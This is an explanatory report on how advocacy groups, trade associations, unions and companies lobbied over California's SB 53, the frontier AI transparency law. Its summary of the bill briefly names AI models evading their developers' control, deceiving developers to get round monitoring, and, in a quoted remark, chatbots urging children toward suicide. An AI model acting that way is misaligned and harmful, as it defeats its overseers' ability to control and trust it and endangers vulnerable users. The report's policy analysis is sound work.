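# Lobbying on California's SB 53 by trade associations, investors and advocacy groups

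## What was SB 53, and how can outside groups shape a California bill?

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that makes developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Advocacy groups, unions, trade associations and AI companies all tried to influence the contents of SB 53. It was a short bill about whistleblowers and public computing in the spring, became a broad transparency bill in July, and lost some of its stricter provisions in September.

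The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as signed by Newsom, sets duties for two tiers of companies. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", their plan for managing catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, but only the large ones must summarise their risk assessments in it. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers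 must also send that office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law bars retaliation against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. A state consortium will plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, if the state funds the work.

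The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Each large developer writes its own plan, and the state can penalise it for breaking that plan, but the law sets no technical standard for how safe a model must be.

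### How a bill moves, and where outsiders can act

Outside groups can shape a bill before it exists. In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes the bill, helps to draft it and campaigns for it. SB 53 had three sponsors, the advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a staff summary for senators, lists them under "source". Sponsors also have an advantage later, because the author usually picks the main supporting witnesses from among them.

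A Senate bill goes first to one or more policy committees, then to the Appropriations Committee, which weighs its cost to the state, and then to a vote of the full Senate. The Assembly repeats the sequence. If the Assembly changes the text, the Senate must vote again to accept the changes, a step called concurrence.

Before a committee hearing, groups send letters and register a position. They can support the bill, oppose it, or "oppose unless amended", meaning they will drop their opposition if the bill's author makes the changes they name. Committee staff then write an analysis that explains the bill, quotes some of the letters and lists the positions. Being quoted in the analysis can matter more to a lobbyist than speaking at the hearing. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the hearing on 11 September, shows that the chair,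 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each. Anyone else could give only a name, an organisation and a position. Ronak Daylami, who spoke for the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the state's main business lobby, did not use the two minutes, but referred members to CalChamber's letter and thanked the committee for covering its concerns in the analysis. Staff had reproduced about two pages of those concerns.

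The lists of groups' positions may be out of date, and they sometimes differ. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for that September hearing, warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. It listed CalChamber and the technology trade association TechNet as "oppose unless amended", while the Senate's floor staff listed both simply under "opposition" the same week.

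Most bills with a significant cost also pass through the suspense file. The Appropriations Committee in each house sets them aside and later decides on them all in one sitting, without testimony. Some die there, and others come out with amendments. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) put the bill's cost to the Department of Justice at about $2 million a year, on top of an estimated $2.5 million for planning CalCompute. The bill went onto the file in both houses and came out amended both times. A group that wants a change at this stage has to ask for it in private or in writing.

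Negotiation can go on after the committees have finished. On 5 September Wiener amended SB 53 on the Assembly floor so substantially that the Assembly sent it back to the privacy committee under its Rule 77.2. He told that committee that the changes followed intensive work with "stakeholders including the administration", meaning Newsom's staff. It is much harder to establish who asked for which change. The San Francisco Public Press reported in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that it had requested records that might reveal who had influenced the bill, but the Senate Rules Committee supplied only an archive of letters to other committees. Wiener could not recall the details of the late amendments, and a spokesperson declined to name the people and organisations involved. The public record of the last weeks therefore consists mostly of letters,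 hearings and successive versions of the bill, with little about the conversations behind the changes.

Because the governor can sign or veto a bill, outside groups have one last person to persuade, and the governor's staff have influence over the text well before the bill arrives. While SB 53 awaited Newsom's decision, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener published *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a collection of endorsements from researchers, startup founders and civil-society groups. Two of the endorsers, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged Newsom to sign.

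### The veto of SB 1047 and the working group report

Newsom's earlier veto of SB 1047 shaped the argument over SB 53 from the start. SB 1047 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have created a state board to oversee the rules and barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and 30% for repeat offences. Venture-capital investors were among those who campaigned against it.

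In the veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what the models could do. But he agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences, and accepted that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did not act. Supporters and opponents of a new bill could therefore both quote the message.

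On the day of the veto Newsom also announced a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They released a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. The report endorsed no particular bill. Its general approach was "trust but verify", and its main recommendations were these:

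- Developers should disclose the risks of their models, the measures they take against them, and the results of tests before release, including tests by outsiders.
- Developers should have to report serious incidents, while users could report them voluntarily.
- Whistleblower protection might extend to dangerous conduct that breaks no existing law, such as releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy.
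- Lawmakers should avoid relying on one fixed threshold to decide which models a law covers, and should be able to change both the numbers and the measures themselves.

Both sides cited the report. A coalition led by the Secure AI Project matched SB 53's provisions to the report's recommendations on disclosure, testing, incident reporting and whistleblowers, and said the bill implemented them. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, another technology trade association, pointed to a passage that cautioned against thresholds based on company size. The working group had reasoned that such thresholds could miss small developers with powerful models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and catch large firms from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. This was a fair objection to SB 53's revenue test, which the report had not recommended. The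 sponsors also had a good case, since most of the bill's main parts correspond to recommendations. After the signing, the working group's leaders were measured, writing in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the act "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

### The bill's path in 2025

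The dates and votes below follow LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a record of the bill's history and roll calls.

| Date (2025) | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 25 March | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 13-0 |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 13-0 |
| 21 April | Senate Appropriations Committee places it on the suspense file | 6-0 |
| 23 May | Senate Appropriations Committee passes it with amendments | 6-0 |
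| 28 May | Full Senate | 37-0 |
| 1 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 12-0 |
| 8 July | Wiener expands the bill with safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting | |
| 16 July | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which adds audits and a $100 million revenue threshold | 10-0 |
| 20 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee places it on the suspense file | |
| 29 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee passes it with amendments | 11-1 |
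| 2 September | Amended text, with the audits removed and the revenue threshold now at $500 million | |
| 5 September | Further amendments on the Assembly floor, which among other things send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the attorney general | |
| 11 September | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, second hearing | 12-1 |
| 12 September | Full Assembly | 59-7 |
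| 13 September | Senate concurrence | 29-8 |
| 23 September | The Legislature sends the bill to Newsom | |
| 29 September | Newsom signs it | |

A few of these entries differ between records. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) and the bill's official history both give the July committee vote as 9-0, but the committee's roll call lists ten members in favour. The Senate's floor staff printed a provisional Assembly vote of 45-7 before the roll call was available, and the final count was 59-7. LegiScan lists the concurrence vote under both 12 and 13 September, while the bill's history gives the later date.

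The Senate's 37-0 vote in May is weak evidence of support for the law that Newsom signed, because the bill then protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute but included no duty to publish a safety plan. Its subject was much the same on 1 July, when the Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Agenda* (2025) still listed it as "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". Nobody voted against SB 53 in committee or on either floor until 29 August.

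Organised opposition is just as hard to find in the early record. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for the 8 April hearing, lists 16 supporters, including the three sponsors, and says "None received" under opposition. The committee recommended the bill for the consent calendar, a list of uncontroversial bills that members pass together without debate. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for the 16 July hearing, names two opponents, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. It also reports that CalChamber and a group of technology trade associations would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it. CalChamber and its allies later referred to a letter they had sent on 12 July, four days after the expansion.

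The timing suggests that the new duties to publish and report prompted the trade associations to oppose the bill, although they also objected to the whistleblower provisions. They may have had concerns earlier. The April analysis recorded only that no "timely" opposition had arrived, and it predates any letters sent in May or June. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, hinted at earlier misgivings in its letter on the expanded bill. It complained that Wiener had replaced "critical risk", the term used in the spring text, with "catastrophic risk" while "the underlying problem persists".

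## Who sponsored the bill, and how did the sponsors argue for it?

SB 53 was sponsored by Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Encode and the Secure AI Project campaigned mainly for rules on the developers of the most powerful models. Economic Security California Action also backed those rules, but gave at least as much attention to CalCompute, the public computing cluster. All three told lawmakers that the bill carried out the recommendations of Governor Newsom's own working group.

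### The three sponsors

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, at age 15. Goldman reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025) that Encode had three full-time employees when Newsom signed the bill, and that Revanur was not one of them because she was still in college. She and Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel and vice-president of state affairs, both spoke for the group on SB 53. Encode has used several names, and in July committee staff listed it three times among the bill's supporters, as Encode, Encode Justice and Encode AI Corporation.

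Encode had spent part of the spring fighting a proposal in Congress for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In a 9 July press release, the group said it had led five open letters against the ban, representing more than 150 organisations and 850 parents (Encode AI, 2025). In a later interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Revanur argued that a state bill need not be transformative by itself, because each win raises the bar for the next one. That helps explain why Encode would put its effort into a bill much narrower than SB 1047.

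Thomas Woodside, co-founder and senior policy adviser of the policy group Secure AI Project, was the group's main spokesperson on the bill. In the July press release, he described the aim as "visibility into how AI developers are keeping their AI systems secure".

Teri Olle directs Economic Security California Action, an affiliate of the economic-policy group Economic Security California. At least this one of SB 53's three sponsors had also sponsored SB 1047, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed that bill, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one. Olle called 2024 "a huge learning year for everyone". By mid-July 2025, 38 organisations had registered support for SB 53 (counting Encode once), two had registered opposition and four had asked for amendments. Comparing these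 figures somewhat overstates the difference between the bills, because Wiener had expanded SB 53 only a week earlier and opponents had had little time to organise.

Much less information is available about who funds the sponsors. None of them named its donors in the July press release, the joint letter of 7 August or the statements on the bill's passage. Encode has said that Elon Musk does not fund it. Encode's funding later became part of a dispute with OpenAI.

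### Safety and public computing in one bill

Wiener had already combined safety rules with CalCompute in SB 1047, which would have set up a consortium to plan the cluster. The spring version of SB 53 kept that plan alongside the whistleblower protections. CalCompute, Economic Security California Action's main interest, was therefore in the bill months before the safety frameworks were.

The case for CalCompute starts with the cost of training and studying large models. In their July analysis, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that universities lack the computing power to do research at the scale large developers do. As a result, the people who would normally study whether a new technology is safe cannot keep up. This argument best connects the two halves of the bill, because researchers with their own computing power could test safety claims that they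 would otherwise have to accept from developers' reports.

Olle's argument was more about market power. *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025), from Economic Security California Action, named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the companies that control the infrastructure. Olle said their "gatekeeping" locked out researchers and entrepreneurs who might work on medicine, climate change or disaster response. The group called CalCompute a "public option", meaning a publicly run alternative to private services.

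The bill's CalCompute provision also helped the sponsors answer the familiar objection that regulating AI would drive out innovation. In their July letter, they wrote that CalCompute would support smaller startups in particular, and noted that New York was already building a similar cluster.

The sponsors could emphasise different parts of the bill without contradicting each other. Encode's July press release mentions the CalCompute cluster only in a quotation from Olle, while Economic Security California Action's September statement put computing before the safety rules. No developer's duties under the bill depended on CalCompute, so the sponsors were uniting two causes as much as backing a single policy.

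The bill provided for a plan for a cluster but did not guarantee that the state would build one. Under the July text, a 14-member consortium would have until 1 January 2027 to report on the cluster's cost, funding, governance and users. Academic institutions and national laboratories would have four seats, technology experts another four, and labour organisations and public-interest groups three each. The consortium would try to place the cluster within the University of California, which registered its support for the bill. These provisions would take effect only if the Legislature provided money. In Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025), Olle said that "we have an investment in the computing power". This went well beyond what the law had secured. The sponsors had been more careful in their joint letter, writing that the bill would "set in motion" CalCompute.

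### The July letter and the working group report

The sponsors argued most fully for the expanded bill in a July letter, which the Secure AI Project sent with a coalition of allied groups. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee reproduced it in their analysis for the 16 July hearing. The signatories conceded at the start that the working group had endorsed no specific legislation, but they called its report the foundation for SB 53. They then paired each main part of the bill with a passage from the report, though some of the passages match the bill much more closely than others.

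To justify requiring safety frameworks, the sponsors quoted the working group's view that transparency about risks and mitigations is the foundation for understanding how developers manage risk. The quoted passage supports the duty to publish a framework but does not address the bill's requirement that developers follow it. The sponsors traced some of the framework's required contents, such as cybersecurity and the risks of models a company uses internally, to the working group's report. For others, they relied on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that rates developers' openness, because the report cites it prominently. This is weaker support, since the working group could cite an index without wanting its contents made law.

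The working group had called it "vital" that people can see the assessments that developers or outsiders make before a model's release. The July bill required developers to publish the results of both kinds of assessment in transparency reports, but only for catastrophic risk, while the working group had written about capabilities and risks in general. The sponsors also used the working group's report to defend requiring developers to explain why they released a model that posed a catastrophic risk. They cited a passage on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

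Incident reporting was the closest match. Like the working group, the July bill made reporting compulsory for developers and voluntary for the public. It covered four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death, injury or damage to property.
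- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this.

The sponsors slightly overstated the report's support for whistleblower protections. They wrote that it "recommends strengthening" them, but in the passage they quoted, the working group said only that policymakers "may consider" covering reports of more than violations of the law. The bill followed that suggestion by protecting employees who reported a catastrophic risk even if their employer had broken no law. The final law protects a smaller group of employees, a change that Encode later defended.

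The July bill only partly followed the working group's advice on adjustable thresholds. It let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation, weighing factors such as how easily outsiders could verify who was covered. Until the attorney general did so, the bill relied on the compute threshold alone. The new definition could include only well-resourced companies at the frontier, so if smaller developers turned out to be dangerous, the attorney general would have to ask the Legislature for another law. The sponsors also did not mention the working group's advice that compute thresholds may work best as an initial filter to find companies that deserve closer scrutiny.

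They also left out one of the report's main themes, third-party risk assessment. The working group had called it "essential" because developers alone could not fully understand the risks of their technology. At that point SB 53 required a company to disclose any outside assessment it had commissioned, but not to commission one. The committee's staff described auditing as a key element of the report that the bill did not yet address, and Wiener agreed to add yearly third-party audits from 2030.

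Even those audits differed from the working group's preference for large numbers of outside evaluators with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. Under the amendment, the developer would hire the auditor, mainly to check whether the company had followed its own safety framework. Such an audit could catch violations of the framework but might not reveal that a model was dangerous.

The sponsors also claimed that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", which is harder to check against the report. Encode said in a press release that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all made voluntary commitments, and that writing them into law would level the playing field. If the companies were already doing all this, the bill would change little, but the sponsors argued that nothing obliged them to tell the public how they managed risk or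 to report serious incidents. This is a reasonable answer, because a company can drop a voluntary commitment. The claim that the requirements were minimal is more doubtful, because committee staff found that the documents companies published with new models varied widely in detail. Some developers would therefore probably have had to do considerably more than others.

### The August letter: costs and audits

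On 7 August the sponsors wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Woodside, Calvin and Olle signed the letter for the sponsors, alongside representatives of 31 other organisations (Encode AI, 2025). Most of the text repeats the July letter. The main addition is a paragraph on what the bill would cost the state.

The sponsors argued that CalCompute would add no cost, because the provision depended on the Legislature funding it. Other costs would come from incident reports, possible new regulations and enforcement. They wrote that the state would more than recover the money if enforcement led to a penalty.

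That was optimistic. Under the July amendments, the maximum penalty was $10,000 for the least serious violations, $1 million for a first violation of the most serious kind, and $10 million for a repeat. To cover the Department of Justice's estimated costs of about $2 million a year, the state would have needed to collect the maximum every year for two first violations of the most serious kind, or for 200 of the least serious. A penalty for a repeated serious violation could have paid for several years of enforcement, but the state could not have relied on one in its budget.

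The bill now included the third-party audits, but the sponsors mentioned them in only one sentence, in a summary of the bill. They listed the same four "key recommendations" as in July and did not quote the working group on the value of independent assessment, which would have been an obvious argument to add. Three weeks later, the Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments that removed the audits. The sponsors may have defended the audits in private, but the privacy committee's staff made a much fuller written case for them than the sponsors did in either letter.

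### Why the sponsors argued from the governor's report

The sponsors addressed their letters to legislators, but their argument was also well suited to persuading Newsom. He had faulted SB 1047 for lacking an empirical basis and had then commissioned the report, so it would have been awkward for him to veto a bill made up mostly of measures his own experts had recommended.

The sponsors also used the report to address uncertain evidence about AI risks. The working group had written that some risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, had "unclear but growing evidence". Opponents could cite this as a reason to wait, but the sponsors argued that SB 53 would help gather the missing evidence by requiring companies to publish their assessments and report incidents. The same argument could not have worked for SB 1047, because the state can require disclosure before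 anyone knows which models are dangerous, but it has to judge which ones are dangerous to ban their release.

The veto message had left open the possibility of a California-only law. Olle also drew on this, contrasting the recommendations of "Gov. Newsom's AI commission" with federal inaction.

Because the sponsors relied on the report, opponents could search it for passages that did not fit the bill, and the trade associations did so. Relying on the report also did not answer Newsom's objection that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, because SB 53 had much the same focus. In response, the sponsors could only point to the attorney general's duty to alert the Legislature if smaller developers became a serious risk. Newsom signed the bill anyway. The appeal to his report probably helped, but his staff had also taken part in negotiating the text, and it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

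### OpenAI's subpoena to Encode

While the bill was before the Assembly, OpenAI demanded documents from Encode, one of the bill's sponsors. According to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, the company served two subpoenas in early August, one on Encode and one on Calvin personally. A party to a lawsuit can use a subpoena to legally demand evidence from people outside the case. OpenAI sent these as part of Musk's lawsuit challenging its plan to become a for-profit business. Encode had filed an amicus brief, a submission from an outsider to the case, supporting some of Musk's arguments.

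The San Francisco Standard reported the subpoenas in September and linked them to OpenAI's suspicion that rich competitors were funding its critics. According to The Decoder's account of that story, *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary described the effort as a way to expose conflicts of interest. The demand for communications about SB 53 attracted wide attention only on 10 October, when Calvin described it on X. He told Goldman that he had waited for Newsom to sign the bill because he did not want it to become a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting.

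Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded by publishing the nine requests. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI #15*, reprinted them and both sides' posts, with commentary hostile to OpenAI. Several requests concerned possible links between Encode and Musk, Meta or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Others were for documents showing all of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates, and for everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance. The seventh was for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including any involving Musk.

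Calvin wrote that OpenAI had used the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He said that Musk did not fund Encode, had never spoken to it and was not behind SB 53. He accepted that a request limited to Encode's funders and any contact with Musk might have been in good faith. But he said OpenAI had sent a sheriff's deputy to his home and asked for private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

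Kwon called the subpoena a routine step. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor, because Encode had entered the case on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding. He said it was standard to ask for "all" documents and that lawyers would then negotiate the request down. He added that deputies often deliver legal papers as a part-time job, and that the delivery firm had phoned Calvin beforehand. But Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great".

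The published list confirms the central fact in Calvin's account, because the seventh request covered communications about SB 53 that had nothing to do with Musk. It does not show why OpenAI made the request. Kwon's point about standard wording may explain the word "all", but it is less convincing as a reason for making the bill a separate subject. He also wrote that OpenAI had been asking who funded Encode's work on SB 53, which suggests the company's interest in the bill was deliberate.

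The two men also disagreed about OpenAI's position on the bill. Kwon said the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. OpenAI was not among the registered opponents in July, but it had written to Newsom's office asking the state to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for AI. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had signed the European code. The proposal could therefore have let OpenAI avoid many of the new duties, and Calvin had good reason to regard it as more than a technical comment.

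OpenAI also subpoenaed other groups. At least seven nonprofits disclosed receiving subpoenas, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. They included the Future of Life Institute, which had signed the sponsors' August letter. Another signatory, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, received a subpoena at home in Oklahoma, but it did not mention SB 53.

Encode objected to the subpoena and handed over no documents. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon described the exchanges between the lawyers as civil, and wrote in October that the period for gathering evidence had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. Neither reported a court ruling on the request about SB 53, but Calvin said a magistrate judge had criticised how OpenAI gathered evidence in the Musk case more generally. Koenig reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy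 Offer, Meta's Role* (2025) that a magistrate judge temporarily blocked the company on 29 August from seeking more evidence about Musk's offer to buy it and any role Meta had played in the offer.

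## Which unions, child-safety groups and privacy groups supported it, and why?

Three labour organisations registered support for SB 53: the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) in California, a council of ironworkers' unions, and the state's main labour federation. They gave almost no public explanation, and no union sponsored the bill. Child-safety groups mostly joined in September. They argued that lawmakers had failed to regulate social media in time and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

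### The lists of supporters

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 40 supporters for the 16 July hearing and 56 in their September analysis. Encode accounts for three entries in each list, so the actual totals are 38 and 54. Every July supporter was still listed in September. The lists are alphabetical and do not describe the supporters, so the sorting below is approximate, and some groups could go in more than one row.

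| Kind of supporter | July | September | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and AI policy groups | 17 | 19 | Encode, Secure AI Project, Redwood Research |
| Unions | 2 | 3 | SEIU California |
| Groups for children, young people and parents | 3 | 12 | Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction |
| Privacy and whistleblower groups | 2 | 4 | Oakland Privacy, The Signals Network |
| Small firms and investment funds | 5 | 6 | Elicit, Depict.ai |
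| Large AI developers | 0 | 1 | Anthropic |
| Others | 9 | 9 | University of California, TechEquity Action |

AI safety and policy groups made up nearly half of the July list of supporters. Nine of the 16 supporters that staff added by September were groups for children, young people or parents. Staff also added Anthropic, which KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* described as the first large AI company to back the bill.

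These counts are approximate. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' list of 48 supporters, verified on 9 September, includes the California Democratic Party, the Little Hoover Commission (a state oversight body) and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation. None of these three is on the Assembly's list from two days later. Senate staff also listed both "Safe AI Future" and "Secure AI Future", which may be the same group. The Abundance Network's representative supported the bill at the July hearing, but the group is on none of these lists.

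### What the unions wanted from it

SEIU California and the District Council of Iron Workers of the State of California and Vicinity were on the July list, but neither was among the 16 supporters that the Senate Judiciary Committee had listed in April. The California Federation of Labor Unions is first listed in September, but its representative, Ivan Fernandez, had already declared support at the 16 July hearing, according to the CalMatters transcript. Megan Abell did the same for TechEquity Action, which is an advocacy group rather than a union and works on how the technology industry affects workers and tenants.

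Unions stood to gain most directly from the bill's CalCompute provisions. The Speaker of the Assembly would choose the planning consortium's three labour members from "impacted workforce labor organizations". The consortium would study the state's technology workforce and recommend ways for CalCompute to give priority to existing public employees. These recommendations could matter to SEIU, which represents many of those employees, though they would not guarantee anyone a job.

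The workforce study and the recommendation on public employees may have made the bill more attractive to labour. But both were already in the April text, when no union had registered support, so they do not explain why the unions joined when they did. The unions may have waited until the bill reached the Assembly.

The bill also protected workers from retaliation. Under the July text, an employee who sued had to show that reporting a danger had contributed to the punishment. The company then had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. A court could award lawyers' fees to an employee who won. These protections also covered contractors until September, when Wiener removed contractors from the bill. Few members of the unions on the list build frontier AI models, so most would never have used these rights. The unions may have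 cared more about the precedent, especially the extension to contractors, but they did not say so publicly.

SB 53 did little about the effects of AI on ordinary jobs. Wiener told the July hearing that jobs were "in some ways" the hardest issue and also mentioned automated decisions about employment, but the bill regulated neither. Committee staff listed labour-market disruption among the risks of frontier AI, though the bill's definition of catastrophic risk did not cover it.

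### The unions' effort on SB 7

The labour federation put far more visible effort into Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", than into SB 53. It sponsored SB 7, which dealt with automated decisions at work. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 7* described support from a wide coalition of labour organisations and advocacy groups, including the California Nurses Association.

Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, campaigned for SB 7 by name. *CA Senate Approves McNerney's No Robo Bosses Act*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, quotes her saying that no worker should have to answer to a robot boss. It puts the federation's size at over 1,300 unions with 2.3 million members. When the bill passed the Legislature, the office's *CA Legislature OKs McNerney's No Robo Bosses Act* included another statement from her, which begins "Bosses should have souls".

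Gonzalez (2025) asked Newsom in a letter to sign SB 7. Gonzalez wrote that the bill would require a person to review an automated system's decision to discipline or fire a worker or deactivate their account, and to have other evidence to support it. Workers could also ask once a year to see the data that such a system had collected about them over 12 months. Gonzalez stressed that the bill banned no technology.

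The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered both bills on the same day (*SB 7*, 2025). At that day's hearing on SB 53, Fernandez gave only a name, an organisation and a position. No union was a main witness there or at the September hearing, and neither of the committee's analyses of SB 53 quotes a union. The unions probably sent letters to be listed as supporters, but staff reproduced the sponsors' coalition letter in July and Anthropic's in September.

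This difference in effort makes sense because SB 7 would have affected any union member whose employer used software to decide on discipline or dismissal, while SB 53 mainly concerned a few AI companies. SB 7 also needed more help because it passed more narrowly, by 45-17 in the Assembly and 28-9 in the Senate. It did not become law, and in April 2026 McNerney presented a successor, SB 947, to the Senate's labour committee (transcript in CalMatters, 2026). Supporting SB 53 seems to have taken the federation little effort on top of its other work on AI, and there is little sign that it tried to shape the bill's text.

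### Privacy and whistleblower groups

Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance, was listed as a supporter by April, when the bill covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, was listed by July. SB 53 gives people no new rights over their personal data, so Oakland Privacy presumably supported it because it would make powerful companies more open.

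The fullest case for the whistleblower provisions is in a coalition letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in April. The coalition, which included all three sponsors, argued that AI researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know if a product threatened public safety. Their contracts often contained broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms that could stop them from reporting the threat, even to a government authority.

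Like the working group, the coalition noted that dangerous conduct at an AI company may not break any law. In older industries, a serious hazard usually violates some safety rule, and the law protects employees who report the violation. The argument is strong because it explains why a general whistleblower law might fail at AI companies specifically. CalChamber later disputed it, arguing that existing law was enough.

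The letter also defended the requirement for an anonymous internal reporting channel. It noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes, and argued that employees at other companies might fear being fired if they went to their supervisors. An internal channel could also let companies settle some problems without involving the government.

### The comparison with social media

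On 24 September, the day after the Legislature sent SB 53 to Newsom, 23 groups sent him a joint letter urging him to support it (Encode, 2025). Encode and Design It For Us, a youth group that campaigns for safer social media, headed the list of signatories. The others included Common Sense Media, ParentsTogether Action, Suicide Awareness Voices of Education and the Public Interest Privacy Center. The bill's other two sponsors did not sign, and neither did any union.

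The signatories said they had spent years dealing with the harm social media had done to young people, which policymakers had failed to foresee 15 years earlier. They wrote that the companies that profited from social media were now leading the race to build advanced AI, and that some were already adding their most advanced models to services that millions of young people used. The groups argued that if similar rules had applied to social media from the start, the public would have known what the companies were doing, or refusing to do, about the risks.

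They cited Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, who both worked at Facebook and later spoke publicly about harm to its young users. They argued in the letter that the two could have come forward years earlier if they had had legal protection.

Adam Billen, Encode's vice-president of public policy, had already told legislators at the 11 September hearing that AI "seems to be going down the same path as unregulated social media", according to CalMatters. Wiener had also told the July hearing that lawmakers "did nothing for many years" about social media.

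The comparison with social media is a persuasive argument for acting early. Companies often know about a product's dangers before the public does, and a disclosure law can narrow that gap without anyone having to predict exactly what will go wrong. But the comparison is much weaker as a description of what SB 53 would do for children. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could cause mass casualties or enormous damage in a single incident. Social media has mostly harmed young people one at a time, so a law with the same threshold would have missed most of that harm. Its whistleblower protections would probably not have covered an employee who reported that an app was making teenagers depressed.

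Wiener acknowledged this limit. In July the committee's vice-chair, Diane Dixon, asked whether SB 53 would deal with chatbots "creating horrible things". He answered that it was about "really significant safety risks" and that bills on other problems would continue. In September Wiener mentioned models that had tried to get children to kill themselves, but said this "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". The child-safety groups were therefore supporting a principle they cared about in a bill that dealt mainly with other dangers.

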